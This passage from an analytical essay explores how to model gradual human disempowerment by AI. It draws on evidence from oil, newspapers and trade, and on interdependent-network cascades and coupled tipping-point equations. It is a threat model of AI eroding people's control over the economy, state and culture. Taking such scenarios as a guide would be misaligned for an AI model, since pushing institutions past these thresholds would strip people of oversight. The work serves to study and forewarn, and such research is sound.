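Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments nationalizing their oil industries in the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies had kept most of the profits. They also criticize Haber and Menaldo for following oil countries over time without a comparison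 group. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other states democratized much more.

Their result holds with fixed effects, but its size depends heavily on the year they assume for the change. If it was 1980, an increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers the democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it was 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Profits were transferred gradually and at different times in different countries, so no year is obviously correct. By their own calculation, oil explains at most about 4.5% of the changes in democracy within the authoritarian oil states where they expect it to matter.

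The most persuasive test examines the process in reverse. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Geology and many separate drilling decisions determine the date of the peak, so a government can hardly choose it. Democracy scores followed the sample's average trend before the peak. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale, and about 13 points above it in countries that peaked after 1980. The study also provides the best available evidence on delays. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, protests and electoral competition increased over the following six or seven years, and violent repression declined only after ten years.

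Compared with countries that have no oil, the countries that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind until their peak, then stopped falling further behind. That still fits the theory, but it is a more modest change than the rising curve suggests.

Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the effect is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and they think oil may even have helped some new democracies last. They attribute the differences to each regime's institutions and political allies. Ross's original figures partly support them, since accounting separately for the Arabian Peninsula cut the estimated effect of oil by about 60%, though the effect remained significant. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined earlier studies and found a negative association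 overall, which varied notably between regions and institutions. Combining studies averages out chance errors but cannot remove a bias that most of the studies share.

A modeler could reasonably start by assuming that a large rise in oil income has an effect of zero to about 5 points on a 100-point democracy scale, and run the model at both ends of that range. This range is not yet a coupling strength, because the studies measured the effect of oil income, and none measured how much economic leverage people had lost.

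Applying the oil findings to AI adds more uncertainty, in both directions. Oil seems to have harmed democracy only once governments collected the profits. AI profits go mostly to private companies, which for most countries are foreign, as the oil companies were before the 1970s. A country without an AI industry could lose its wage taxes and gain nothing to replace them, which would make its government poor rather than independent of taxpayers. That government also couldn't turn to taxpayers who still had jobs, as governments with declining oil fields could. On the other hand, even the richest oil monarch needs people to staff the army and the ministries, so the oil studies don't measure any leverage people would lose if machines did that work too. Andersen and colleagues could also observe the process reverse because oil fields run dry, whereas automation has no comparable end date.

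### Local news and government

Research on local newspapers gives clearer evidence that a loss in culture can cause a loss in the state. In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), Snyder and Strömberg used the fact that newspaper markets and US congressional districts overlap well in some places and badly in others, largely by accident. Where the overlap was poor, newspapers wrote less about the local member of Congress, and voters were less able to name their representative. Representatives also did less for their districts. They testified before committees less often and were less likely to vote against their party, and their districts received less federal money.

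*Financing Dies in Darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) found that after a local newspaper closed, the local government's cost of borrowing rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, or $50,000 to $110,000 a year on $100 million of debt. Lenders apparently expected worse management from officials who were watched less closely. The researchers concluded that local economic conditions did not explain the increase, an important check because newspapers close in declining towns and lenders charge those towns more. But borrowing costs measure how lenders see a government, so they could rise even if voters kept all their influence.

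The newspaper studies examine closures, which remove articles, so they cannot show how officials behave when information about them is plentiful and unreliable. AI makes articles cheap to produce. A town might have more local news sites than ever and no reporter at the council meeting, and a model that counts outlets would record a gain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add the problem of checking what is true. In January 2024 an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The calls cost very little to make, but tracing them took an investigation across several states.

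### Import competition and voting

The best evidence on whether economic losers compensate through politics comes from the growth of Chinese imports after 2000. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) compared US districts whose industries competed with these imports to districts whose industries did not. Falling local demand could have changed both imports and voting, so the paper isolated the part of the increase that also appeared in other rich countries, which suggests that changes in China caused it. In presidential elections, the more exposed counties moved towards the Republicans. In congressional elections, exposed areas became less likely to elect moderates. Those with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and those without one became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

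So people did react, as Jedlička's critique of the disempowerment argument would predict. But a change in votes is only an attempt at compensation, and it counts as a negative coupling only if it gives people more control over what the government does. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson, 2024) examines the tariffs that the Trump administration introduced in 2018 and 2019. The tariffs did not measurably raise employment in the industries they protected, and other countries' retaliation cost jobs, mainly in farming. Voters in the protected areas nevertheless became more likely to support Republicans. They had gained a government that acted in their name, but they had not recovered the jobs. Whether they gained leverage depends on the measure. A model that uses vote shares will find more compensation than one that uses wages or the ability to reverse a decision.

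This research also relies on a contrast that AI may not provide. Imports hurt furniture towns and had little effect on university towns, so researchers could compare the two. If AI reduced people's bargaining power equally in every district, the same method would find no effect, however large the reduction. The political response could also differ. Voters in a few hundred factory towns had to persuade a country that was mostly doing well, whereas if AI hurt most voters, they would be a majority from the start.

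### AI companies' money in the 2026 elections

Political spending is the most direct link from the economy to the state, and AI companies and their investors prepared to spend heavily on the 2026 US elections. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation. The network's early targets included Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill in the New York legislature. Anthropic announced in February 2026 it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

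These sums measure effort, not the strength of a coupling. Some of the money supports opposing policies, so adding it up would exaggerate the effect on policy. Donors also give to candidates who already agree with them or are likely to win, so money and votes in Congress would be correlated even if the money changed nothing. A better test would compare how the same legislators voted on AI before and after the spending began. That comparison could still miss much of the effect, because a legislator who sees a colleague attacked for sponsoring a bill may quietly drop a similar one, even if nobody spent money in their own district.

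Companies influenced policy and public attitudes long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which did so for decades while employing people at every level. A modeler should therefore count only the additional influence that companies gain as they come to need fewer people. Campaign finance records show who gave how much to whom, but they do not separate this additional influence from ordinary lobbying.

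## Modeling sudden collapse with interdependent networks

The studies of oil, newspapers and imports suggest how much one loss adds to another, but they can't show whether losses that seem manageable for years could end in a sudden collapse. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) describes a model in which this happens. Nature published the paper in 2010, and physicists have since extended the model in many ways. The mathematics is exact, but few institutions satisfy its assumptions, so a modeler needs to know which assumption produces which result.

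### How failures pass back and forth

Buldyrev and his co-authors use the example of a power grid and the computers that control it. Each power station depends on one computer for instructions, and that computer depends on the station for electricity, so the two are joined by a dependency link. Power lines between stations and data lines between computers are connectivity links.

A node works only if its counterpart works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network, the one connected cluster that contains a sizable share of the nodes. A node in a small cluster fails even if nothing has damaged it. The cascade runs as follows:

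1. An accident destroys a random share of the power stations, and their computers fail with them.
2. The grid breaks into pieces, and every station outside the giant component fails.
3. The computers that depend on those stations fail.
4. The computer network breaks up too, but in different places because its links are different. Computers outside its giant component fail, and so do their stations.
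5. The grid now has fewer stations, so steps 2 to 4 repeat until a round causes no new failures.

If the two networks had identical links, the cascade would stop at step 3, because the remaining computers would still form one cluster.

Suppose each node has four connectivity links on average and the accident destroys 40% of the stations. In a grid that needed no computers, 53% of the stations would still work afterwards. In the interdependent system, the working share falls to 53% when the grid breaks up and then to 43% when the computer network does. The losses then shrink until, with around 30% still working, each round removes less than 1.5 points and the losses seem about to stop. But they grow again, and the working share falls to 25%, 22%, 18%, 11% and finally zero. If the accident destroys 38% of the stations instead of 40%, the losses do stop, and 37% of the nodes keep working.

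### Deriving the condition for collapse

Percolation theory studies when a network stays largely connected after losing nodes. Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011) used it in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* to derive the condition for collapse in a few lines. Their derivation applies to random networks, in which every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link. Let *k* be the average number of links per node, *p* the share of nodes left after the first damage, and *P* the share still working at the end.

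In a large random network, the number of links from a given node to working nodes follows a Poisson distribution with mean *kP*. The chance that it has no such link is exp(−*kP*), so the chance that it has at least one is 1 − exp(−*kP*). In a single network, a node works if it survived the first damage and has at least one link to the working cluster, which gives *P* = *p*(1 − exp(−*kP*)). With *n* fully interdependent networks, it needs such a link in every one of them. The networks' links are independent of one another, so the chances multiply:

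*P* = *p*(1 − exp(−*kP*))^*n*

In *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) proved this law for any number of networks. *P* = 0 always satisfies it, and the system survives if a larger solution also exists.

To find where the larger solution disappears for two or more networks, one can draw both sides of the equation as curves against *P*. As *p* falls, the curve for the right side sinks until it only touches the line for the left side. At that point the two sides are equal and so are their slopes, which gives a second equation:

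1 = *npk* exp(−*kP*)(1 − exp(−*kP*))^(*n*−1)

Dividing the law by this equation removes *p*. Writing *u* for *kP*, what remains is

exp(*u*) = 1 + *nu*

For two networks the solution is *u* = 1.2564. The system therefore collapses when *p* falls below 2.4554/*k*, and just before that a share of 1.2564/*k* still works. For one network the only solution is *u* = 0, so the threshold is 1/*k* and the working share shrinks to nothing as *p* approaches it. With four links per node, the results are:

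| Fully interdependent networks | Lowest surviving share without collapse | First loss that causes collapse | Share still working just before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.614 | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.772 | 23% | 48% |

Adding a network makes the system collapse sooner, while more of it is still working. Extra links within each network have the opposite effect. With eight links per node instead of four, two interdependent networks can lose 69% of their nodes before they collapse. With fewer than about 2.46, they can't hold together even when undamaged.

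In real networks, a few hubs often have far more links than other nodes. Hubs make a single network robust, because random damage seldom hits them and they hold the rest together. But Buldyrev and his colleagues found that interdependent networks with the same average number of links collapsed after less damage when the links were distributed less equally. A hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and if that node drops out of its own network, the hub fails too.

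### Why the end is abrupt

In a single network, a node needs one link to the working cluster. When that cluster is small, halving its size roughly halves a node's chance of having such a link, so a cluster of any size can survive if the surviving nodes have enough links. In two interdependent networks, a node needs a link in both, and halving a small cluster cuts the chance to a quarter. Because the chance falls faster than the cluster's size, a cluster below a certain size cannot survive. With four links per node, that size is 31% of the original network, and the system has no stable state between 31% and zero.

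This result assumes strict dependency, meaning that a node needs a link to the working cluster in both networks. If a link in either network is enough, the two sets of links act as one network with twice as many links per node, and the law becomes *P* = *p*(1 − exp(−2*kP*)). With four links per node in each network, the working share then declines gradually and reaches zero only after a loss of 87.5% of the nodes. Under strict dependency, the same network collapses after a loss of 39%. To know which result applies, a modeler must know whether a government needs both its people's taxes and their votes, or only one of the two.

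### When only some nodes depend on the other network

In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) allowed some nodes to work without a counterpart, as a computer with its own battery might. In one version, every computer depends on a power station but only some stations depend on a computer, and the initial damage is to the stations. The collapse is abrupt if more than about 21% of the stations depend on computers, and gradual if fewer do. This threshold is the same for all sufficiently dense pairs of random networks in which both networks have the same average number of links per node.

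The computer network can collapse even when coupling is weak. At the critical share, with four links per node, it disappears once the accident has destroyed about 54% of the stations, while about 20% keep working. Below that share, failures still travel back and forth between the networks, but the computer network shrinks to nothing without a sudden final drop.

The critical share differs if the dependence is equal in both directions. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, damaged both networks at the start and made the same share of nodes in each network depend on the other. For random networks, the critical share is 1 − (√(2*k* + 1) − 1)/*k*, which is one half when each node has four links (*k* = 4).

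Physicists call this share the coupling strength, but it differs from the coupling strengths in the earlier examples. It is the fraction of nodes that have a dependency link, and each such link passes on a failure completely. A modeler therefore can't compare the earlier coupling of 0.5 between the economy and the state with this critical share.

### The dispute over lattices

Son and his co-authors published their derivation to dispute the claim that interdependence always makes a collapse more abrupt. They agreed that it does in random networks, where any node can link to any other. But roads, cables and pipes mostly run between neighbors, so the team also studied lattices, regular grids in which each node links only to those next to it. They took two copies of a lattice, deleted a different random set of links from each, and made every node depend on the node in the same position in the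 other copy. The working share fell to zero without a jump, and slightly less steeply near the end than in a single lattice.

*Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (Li, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) showed that the way two lattices collapse depends on how far away a node's counterpart can be. The collapse is gradual up to a maximum distance of about eight grid squares and abrupt beyond it. If every counterpart is in the same position, the two lattices behave like one and survive until they have lost 41% of their nodes. If counterparts can be anywhere in the lattice, they collapse after losing 32%. They are most fragile when the maximum distance is about eight squares, where losing 26% is enough.

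Medium distances are dangerous because damage can start in one place and spread. By chance, some region loses more nodes than average and falls apart, leaving a hole. Nodes just outside the hole have counterparts inside it, so they fail too, and the hole grows until it covers the whole lattice. With short distances, many holes start to grow at once and can stop at any stage. With very long distances, failures scatter over the whole lattice, and no region becomes much more damaged than the rest.

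The two sides were therefore describing different networks, and each was right about its own. Bashan and colleagues found a more worrying result for pairs of lattices in which a node can depend on a node anywhere in the other lattice. These collapse abruptly no matter how small the share of dependent nodes is, whereas random networks avoid abrupt collapse if that share is low enough.

For institutions, the distance between two organizations would be measured in the network of contacts rather than on a map. A town's shops may depend on a local bank that depends on the same shops. If they instead depend on a bank in another region, that bank's failure can reach towns that have no dealings with one another. Local dependence would therefore be safer in the model, but only against random damage, which does not include a factory closure that hits the shops and their bank together.

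### Links that two networks share

The random networks in the original model have almost no links in common. If two power stations are connected by a line, their computers are unlikely to be connected too. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (Radicchi, 2015) separates the links that appear in both networks from those that appear in only one. The collapse is gradual when the shared links dominate and abrupt when the others do. Radicchi tested this by starting with two identical networks and swapping the positions of more and more nodes in one of them. The collapse changed from gradual to abrupt as the overlap disappeared.

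Two biological systems, human protein interactions and the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, declined gradually in the calculations. In five of the six pairs of networks, fewer than 10% of the links were shared, so Radicchi attributes the gradual decline to which links were shared rather than how many. The domestic routes of three US airlines, taken two at a time, showed an abrupt drop, but a smaller one than random networks would. Shared connections at all the major airports kept much of the system together.

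Organizations linked in one network are probably often linked in others too. Two firms that trade with each other are more likely than a random pair to use the same bank, sit in the same city or have a director in common. If so, a model that draws each network's links independently would exaggerate the danger of a sudden collapse. A modeler can check for this overlap before simulating a cascade by comparing ownership filings with lists of directors to see which pairs of companies are linked in both.

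### The plateau before the collapse

The slow middle of the cascade in the earlier example becomes much longer near the threshold. Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, explain this by counting how many further failures each failure causes. Exactly at the threshold the average is one, so the number of new failures per round stays roughly constant. An epidemic in which each patient infects one other person soon fades because fewer people remain to infect. But in interdependent networks each failure leaves the giant component thinner, so later failures cause more than one further failure on average. The cascade may die out by chance before this happens, but otherwise it accelerates and destroys the system.

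At the threshold, the length of the plateau grows with the cube root of the number of nodes, so a system with a thousand times as many nodes has a plateau about ten times as long. The chance of collapse depends on the cube of the number of initial failures, divided by the number of nodes. The larger system therefore needs only ten times as many initial failures to have the same chance of collapse.

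Counting how many failures each failure causes does not always give a warning. *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (Xue, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a single lattice in which each node also depends on another node within a fixed distance. When that distance could span the whole lattice, each failure at the threshold caused about one more, as in random networks. When it was shorter but still above eight squares, the average was well below one, which would normally mean that the cascade is dying out. But the failures were concentrated in one region, where they eventually opened a hole that spread through the whole lattice. A national average would miss this, so a modeler would also have to look for regions or sectors where the losses cluster.

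The plateau lasts for a number of rounds, and a round has no fixed length in the model. In the example with a 40% loss, the system collapses after fifteen rounds. Those rounds would take a minute or two if failures pass between power stations and computers in seconds, but they could take sixty years if each round requires voters to notice a change and an election to follow. Institutions also respond at different speeds, so the rounds would overlap and the plateau might not be visible as a separate stage.

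*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, a 2020 review by Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, including Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin, describes the plateau as an opportunity, because a small effort at that stage might stop the cascade. Someone would first have to recognize the plateau. Near the threshold, the outcome also depends on chance. Buldyrev and his co-authors simulated several pairs of random networks with 128,000 nodes each and the same initial damage, just past the theoretical threshold. Some pairs collapsed, and others stabilized with a giant component.

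### A test with superconductors

Physicists have built a system that behaves like the model. In *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) separated two thin superconducting films with a layer that blocks electricity but conducts heat. A superconductor carries current without resistance until it gets too warm or the current gets too strong. The current within each film provides the connectivity links. Heat provides the dependency links between the films, because a segment that loses its superconductivity gives off heat, which can make segments in the other film lose theirs. Both films changed state abruptly and together.

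Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues then measured the plateau in *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems* (2024). They started with both films in the resistant state and lowered the current to just below the level at which superconductivity returns. The resistance barely changed for up to thousands of seconds before suddenly dropping to zero. Heat needs at most about a millionth of a second to cross between the films, so the delay came from a long sequence of small changes. Near the critical current, each change caused about one more, and the plateau lengthened with the cube root of the system's size, as the theory predicts.

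The films lost superconductivity as the current rose, and regained it only after the current fell to a lower level. Between those two levels, their state depended on their history. This is close to what people mean by a tipping point, since lowering the current to just below the level that caused the change does not undo it. Small samples gave off too little heat to couple the films strongly, and they changed gradually and at the same current in both directions.

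The experiments show that the mathematics describes a real physical process. They aren't evidence that ministries or newspapers behave this way, because the researchers built the dependence into the material, and the main question about institutions is whether they have such dependence.

### What the assumptions mean for institutions

If each domain is one node, the economy, the state and culture make a network of three nodes, which is too few for the idea of a giant component to be useful. The share that survives can only be zero, a third, two thirds or one. Even with hundreds of nodes, the threshold is blurred because the outcome depends on chance over a range of damage, and that range narrows only with the square root of the number of nodes. It is ten times as wide for a system of 100 organizations as for one of 10,000.

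A modeler could instead treat each domain as a network of thousands of organizations. In the last row of the table, society collapses once people lose their leverage in 23% of organizations. This threshold is not a forecast, because it applies only if every firm has exactly one counterpart among government bodies and one in culture, such as a newspaper, and all three fail together. Most organizations depend on several others, and many can replace one that fails.

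The outcome also depends on how the counterparts connect. Suppose a firm depends on an agency, the agency on a newspaper and the newspaper on the original firm. These three form a closed group, and the formula applies. If the newspaper depends on a different firm instead, the failure spreads to another agency, another newspaper and so on. Gao and colleagues showed that with random dependency links of this kind, even tiny initial damage destroys the whole system. By their reasoning, with 3,000 organizations in each domain, around eight failures would bring down nearly everything. The diagram by Kulveit and colleagues contains such loops. The calculation shows how strongly the forecast depends on details that no official records contain. It does not show that eight failures could end human control of society.

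Next, a modeler has to choose a cutoff for when an institution counts as failed, because the model allows only working and failed nodes, while leverage can be lost gradually. If the five-member board described earlier needs at least five all-human winning coalitions to count as working, it fails when AI takes the first seat. If it needs only one, it fails when AI takes the third. The cutoff could determine whether the initial damage is above or below the threshold at which the entire system collapses.

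Aleta, Teixeira and colleagues (2025) note in *Multilayer network science*, a review of networks with several types of link, that dependent nodes rarely fail immediately and completely, even in infrastructure. Researchers have therefore turned to studying how one network's resources help another recover. In the original model, a failed node never works again. But people sometimes regain control of an institution, by winning an election or forming a union, and the model would count these institutions as permanently lost.

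The giant component is perhaps the hardest assumption to defend. It would mean that people can influence an institution only while it belongs to one large cluster of institutions that they also influence. But a city council that answers to its voters can still fix the roads when the courts and the national treasury no longer answer to anyone, even if it can't do much else. Valdez and colleagues say that the model can't be applied directly to power grids for a similar reason. A section of a grid can keep running by itself, and operators sometimes separate sections deliberately to stop a cascade.

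The rule that nodes outside the giant component fail also helps make the collapse abrupt. Valdez and colleagues describe work in which a node outside the giant component survives if its cluster has a minimum number of members. When that minimum was small, the collapse became gradual. A modeler who believes that small groups of institutions can remain under human control should therefore not expect a sudden collapse, even if all the dependency links are real.

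Finally, the model removes nodes at random, but AI will not spread at random. Firms that do similar work can automate it at about the same time, and they are often linked. Valdez and colleagues report that when damage is concentrated in one place, a lattice can collapse after losing the same number of nodes, whatever its total size. A model of random damage might therefore overestimate how much damage a country can withstand if one industry dominates several of its neighboring regions.

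### The institutional cases that come closest

Banking satisfies more of these assumptions than most other parts of society. There are many banks, and a bank that loses its license or its access to payments stops operating almost at once. Banks are also linked to the same partners in several ways. Aleta and colleagues describe a network of financial institutions, with a separate layer for each class of derivative, that showed how a shortage of cash in one market spreads to others. In another network, which links countries by their financial claims on one another, separating the types of asset nearly doubled the number of countries that counted as systemically important. But a bank can replace a lender, so the dependence is seldom one-to-one. These networks also describe whether banks stay solvent, and a solvent bank can still ignore its customers.

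Among the institutions that give people leverage, local newspapers and councils come closer to one-to-one dependence. In a town with one newspaper, voters may depend on it to learn what the council does, and the newspaper may depend on the council for access and paid notices. A country has hundreds or thousands of such pairs. However, a newspaper can print without a path to most other newspapers, so the giant-component rule is wrong for it. Voters also still know something about the council after a paper closes, though less than before. The model's dependency links would be reasonable, but it would predict poorly how a wave of closures ends.

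A labor movement could fit the model better, for example in a country where every town has a union branch and a labor party branch. The union branch supplies the party with volunteers, and the party protects the union's right to strike. Each branch also needs its national organization, because a small group of workers can't pay for a long strike and a few local politicians can't change the law. If automation closed enough workplaces, union branches would disappear, the party would lose volunteers and seats, and weaker laws would make it harder for the remaining unions to strike. This example has many nodes (the branches), roughly one-to-one dependence between them, and a plausible reason for each to need a large connected cluster.

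Even here, branches would weaken before they closed. A union with half its members can still strike, and a party with fewer volunteers can still win a seat. To use the model, someone would need several decades of membership records from both organizations to check whether branches failed in pairs. If membership in both declined gradually over many years, the modeler would need equations that let leverage take partial values, not just all or none.

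## Modeling gradual loss with coupled equations

Coupled equations can represent partial losses of leverage by giving each domain a number from 0 (people have all the leverage they started with) to 1 (they have none). The simplest version shows when losses level off and when they keep growing. It has no tipping points, which require an extra assumption about how people recover leverage. Modelers should check that assumption closely, because at least one published model of disempowerment is described as having a tipping point that its equations do not contain.

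### Three domains and six couplings

Three things change the loss in a domain. AI adds to it directly, losses elsewhere add to it through the couplings, and people recover some of it by organizing, suing, striking or voting. If *l* lists the losses in the three domains, *e* the direct pressure on each and *C* the couplings, then

d*l*/d*t* = *e* + *Cl* − *l*

The last term is recovery, at a rate set to 1. This fixes the unit of time: an isolated domain freed from pressure recovers 63% of its loss in one unit. Losses stop changing when recovery balances the additions, which gives the steady state

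*l* = (*I* − *C*)^(−1) *e*

where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The couplings in this example are invented:

| Loss arriving in | From the economy | From the state | From culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | – | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| State | 0.5 | – | 0.3 |
| Culture | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |

Suppose AI puts a pressure of 0.1 on the economy and none on the other two domains. The losses settle at 0.130 in the economy, 0.082 in the state and 0.055 in culture, a total of 0.267 if the three scales are comparable. Without couplings the total would be 0.1, so most of the loss comes from spread. A row is easy to check by hand. For example, the state receives 0.5 × 0.130 from the economy and 0.3 × 0.055 from culture, which add up to 0.082. The check is worth doing because swapping the rows and columns by mistake gives a total of 0.201 and no other sign of an error.

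Now suppose that people who lose leverage in the economy compensate through politics, so that the coupling from the economy to the state is −0.2 instead of 0.5. The loss falls to 0.099 in the economy and 0.027 in culture, and people gain 0.012 in the state. The total loss is 0.115, less than half what it was before, although five of the six couplings still spread losses.

### When losses run away

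Whether losses settle depends on the largest eigenvalue of *C*. This is the factor by which a loss grows or shrinks each time it passes through the couplings, once its distribution among the domains has stopped changing. In the earlier example with two domains and couplings of 0.5 and 0.4, the eigenvalue is the square root of their product, about 0.45. With the three domains it is about 0.55, so each round of losses is a little over half as large as the one before. If all six couplings were about 81% stronger, the eigenvalue would reach 1, and the rounds would stop shrinking, so total losses would keep growing.

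The total rises steeply before the model reaches the runaway condition. Strengthening the couplings by 50% raises it from 0.267 to 0.744. Strengthening them by 75% gives a loss of 1.22 in the economy, which is impossible because people cannot lose more leverage than they have. A modeler should therefore distrust the linear model well before the runaway condition.

Like the product of the two couplings in the earlier example, the eigenvalue is independent of the units of measurement. It changes with the speed of recovery, because each coupling is the rate at which losses arrive divided by the rate at which people reverse them. If people in every domain recovered half as fast, all the couplings would double, the eigenvalue would rise to 1.11, and the society would lose control even with no new links between its institutions.

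Couplings also delay recovery. After the pressure ends, the slowest part of the loss fades at 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 times the rate in an isolated domain, so it takes about 2.2 times as long. If an isolated domain takes one four-year electoral term to recover most of its loss, the coupled system takes about nine years.

### The same formula in disaster planning

Economists and engineers have used this formula for decades. Wassily Leontief's input-output analysis traces how a change in one industry affects its suppliers, their suppliers and so on. In *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, Haimes and Jiang (2001) adapted it to track inoperability, the share of its normal function that a sector has lost. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) applies their model to power cuts. It divides the fall in demand for each sector by the sector's normal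 output, multiplies by the inverse matrix to find every sector's inoperability, and converts inoperability back into money.

Such models get their couplings from records of what industries buy from one another. *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures* (Haimes, Santos and colleagues, 2008) explains that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis collects these records. No equivalent records exist for leverage. An industry also normally pays less for its inputs than it earns from its output, which keeps the largest eigenvalue below 1 and prevents effects in the economic model from growing without limit. No such accounting rule applies to leverage, so a modeler has to check the eigenvalue every time. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) states this condition explicitly, giving the steady state only for a stable matrix. If the eigenvalue is above 1, a computer will usually still return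 meaningless numbers from the steady-state formula, often negative ones that look like gains in leverage.

Haimes and colleagues acknowledge that the basic version averages over a whole region and leaves out how recovery unfolds. *Managing the risk of terrorism to interdependent infrastructure systems* (Lian and Haimes, 2006) presents a later version that follows sectors through time and gives each a resilience coefficient for how quickly it recovers. This version is more useful for modeling leverage, since courts, markets and newspapers recover at different speeds. Both versions were designed for attacks and natural disasters, after which everyone wants the damaged sector to work again. A company that has gained power over its regulator doesn't want the regulator to recover, so borrowing recovery rates from disasters would be a mistake.

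### Adding a tipping point

In the linear model, doubling the pressure doubles every loss, and removing it eventually restores everything. The model has no tipping point, meaning a level beyond which the system moves by itself to a different state and stays there after the original pressure ends. This is because it assumes that people recover the same fraction of a loss however little leverage they have left. That assumption is hard to believe, because losing leverage can remove the means of recovery, as when a union has no members left to strike.

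The simplest correction is to multiply recovery by the leverage that remains, which changes the recovery term from *l* to *l*(1 − *l*). Recovery is then fastest, at 0.25, when people have lost half their leverage, and it falls to zero when they have lost all of it. An isolated domain under a pressure of 0.2 settles at a loss of 0.28. If the pressure is above 0.25, recovery is slower than the pressure at every level of loss, and people lose all their leverage.

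Couplings lower this threshold. In the three-domain example, the economy tips at a pressure of about 0.111, less than half of what it could withstand alone, and causes the state and culture to tip too. Just below the threshold, people have lost only 26% of their leverage in the economy, 22% in the state and 14% in culture.

| Pressure on the economy | Total loss, linear recovery | Total loss, recovery that needs leverage |
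|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.267 | 0.419 |
| 0.12 | 0.320 | 3 (all leverage in all three domains) |

The couplings also make the collapse permanent. If the economy were isolated, any remaining leverage would grow back once all the pressure was removed. In the coupled system, total losses in the state and culture add 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 to the economy's loss per unit of time, while people can recover at most 0.25. Abolishing every AI system in the economy would therefore not help, and even restoring all leverage there would fail because losses in the other two domains would erode it again.

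These numbers follow from one invented recovery term, and other terms give other thresholds. Researchers who study climate and ecosystems often use a cubic term instead. Klose, Karle and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, describe each system, such as a lake or an ice sheet, by

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ + *c* + *d* × (state of the other system)

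where *c* is the pressure and *d* the coupling. The normal state is near −1 and the tipped state near +1. An isolated system tips when *c* passes 0.385. With a coupling of 0.1, the threshold of the second system is about 0.485 while the first is normal and 0.285 after the first has tipped. So a positive coupling protects the second system until the first one fails. The linear example leaves this out because it measures losses from zero, so a healthy economy does nothing to support the state. A modeler who thinks that strong unions help to keep elections fair should include that support, which would make the system more stable at first and its collapse more abrupt.

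*Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (2019) shows that one tipped system can tip a second system that is under no pressure of its own only if the coupling exceeds the second system's threshold divided by the size of the first one's jump. Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2014), in *Coupled catastrophes*, show that tipping can also skip a system. The first system slightly shifts a second, which does not tip but passes on enough of the change to tip a third that was already close to its threshold. They looked for this pattern in the Arab Spring, using Facebook friendships between countries, and found ten chains in which protests seemed to skip the middle country. That was more than in 93.3% of networks with randomly reassigned protest dates, which is suggestive evidence at best. If losses of leverage can skip an institution in the same way, an observer who tracks only large losses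 would miss the connection.

### How long people have to react

Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements*, stress that a system takes time to tip after passing a threshold and can recover if the pressure falls again soon enough. In the isolated domain with a threshold of 0.25, if the pressure is 0.26, people have about 25 units of time to cut it to 0.20 and avoid collapse. If it is 0.35, they have about five. At four years per unit, they have about 100 years in the first case and 20 in the second.

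The speed of each domain also matters. In the accelerating cascades that Ritchie and colleagues describe, a slow system pushes a fast one over its threshold, and the fast one can finish tipping before the slow one does. Suppose people lose leverage in labor markets over thirty years, while a news industry can collapse in three. The news industry might then be lost in the middle of the economic decline, and someone comparing the dates might mistakenly conclude that culture failed first and caused the rest. Conversely, a brief shock to a fast domain may end before a slow one, such as a constitution, has time to respond. The steady-state formula omits timing, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

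### A published model that can only decline

The closest attempt to write equations for gradual disempowerment is *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo. Sahoo argues that AI systems direct attention to visible crises, that institutions delegate decisions to AI to keep up, and that officials then lose the ability to challenge what the AI recommends. The model has two equations:

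next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − *δ* × delegation − *α* if the capacity goes unused)

delegation = *f*(salience, 1/capacity)

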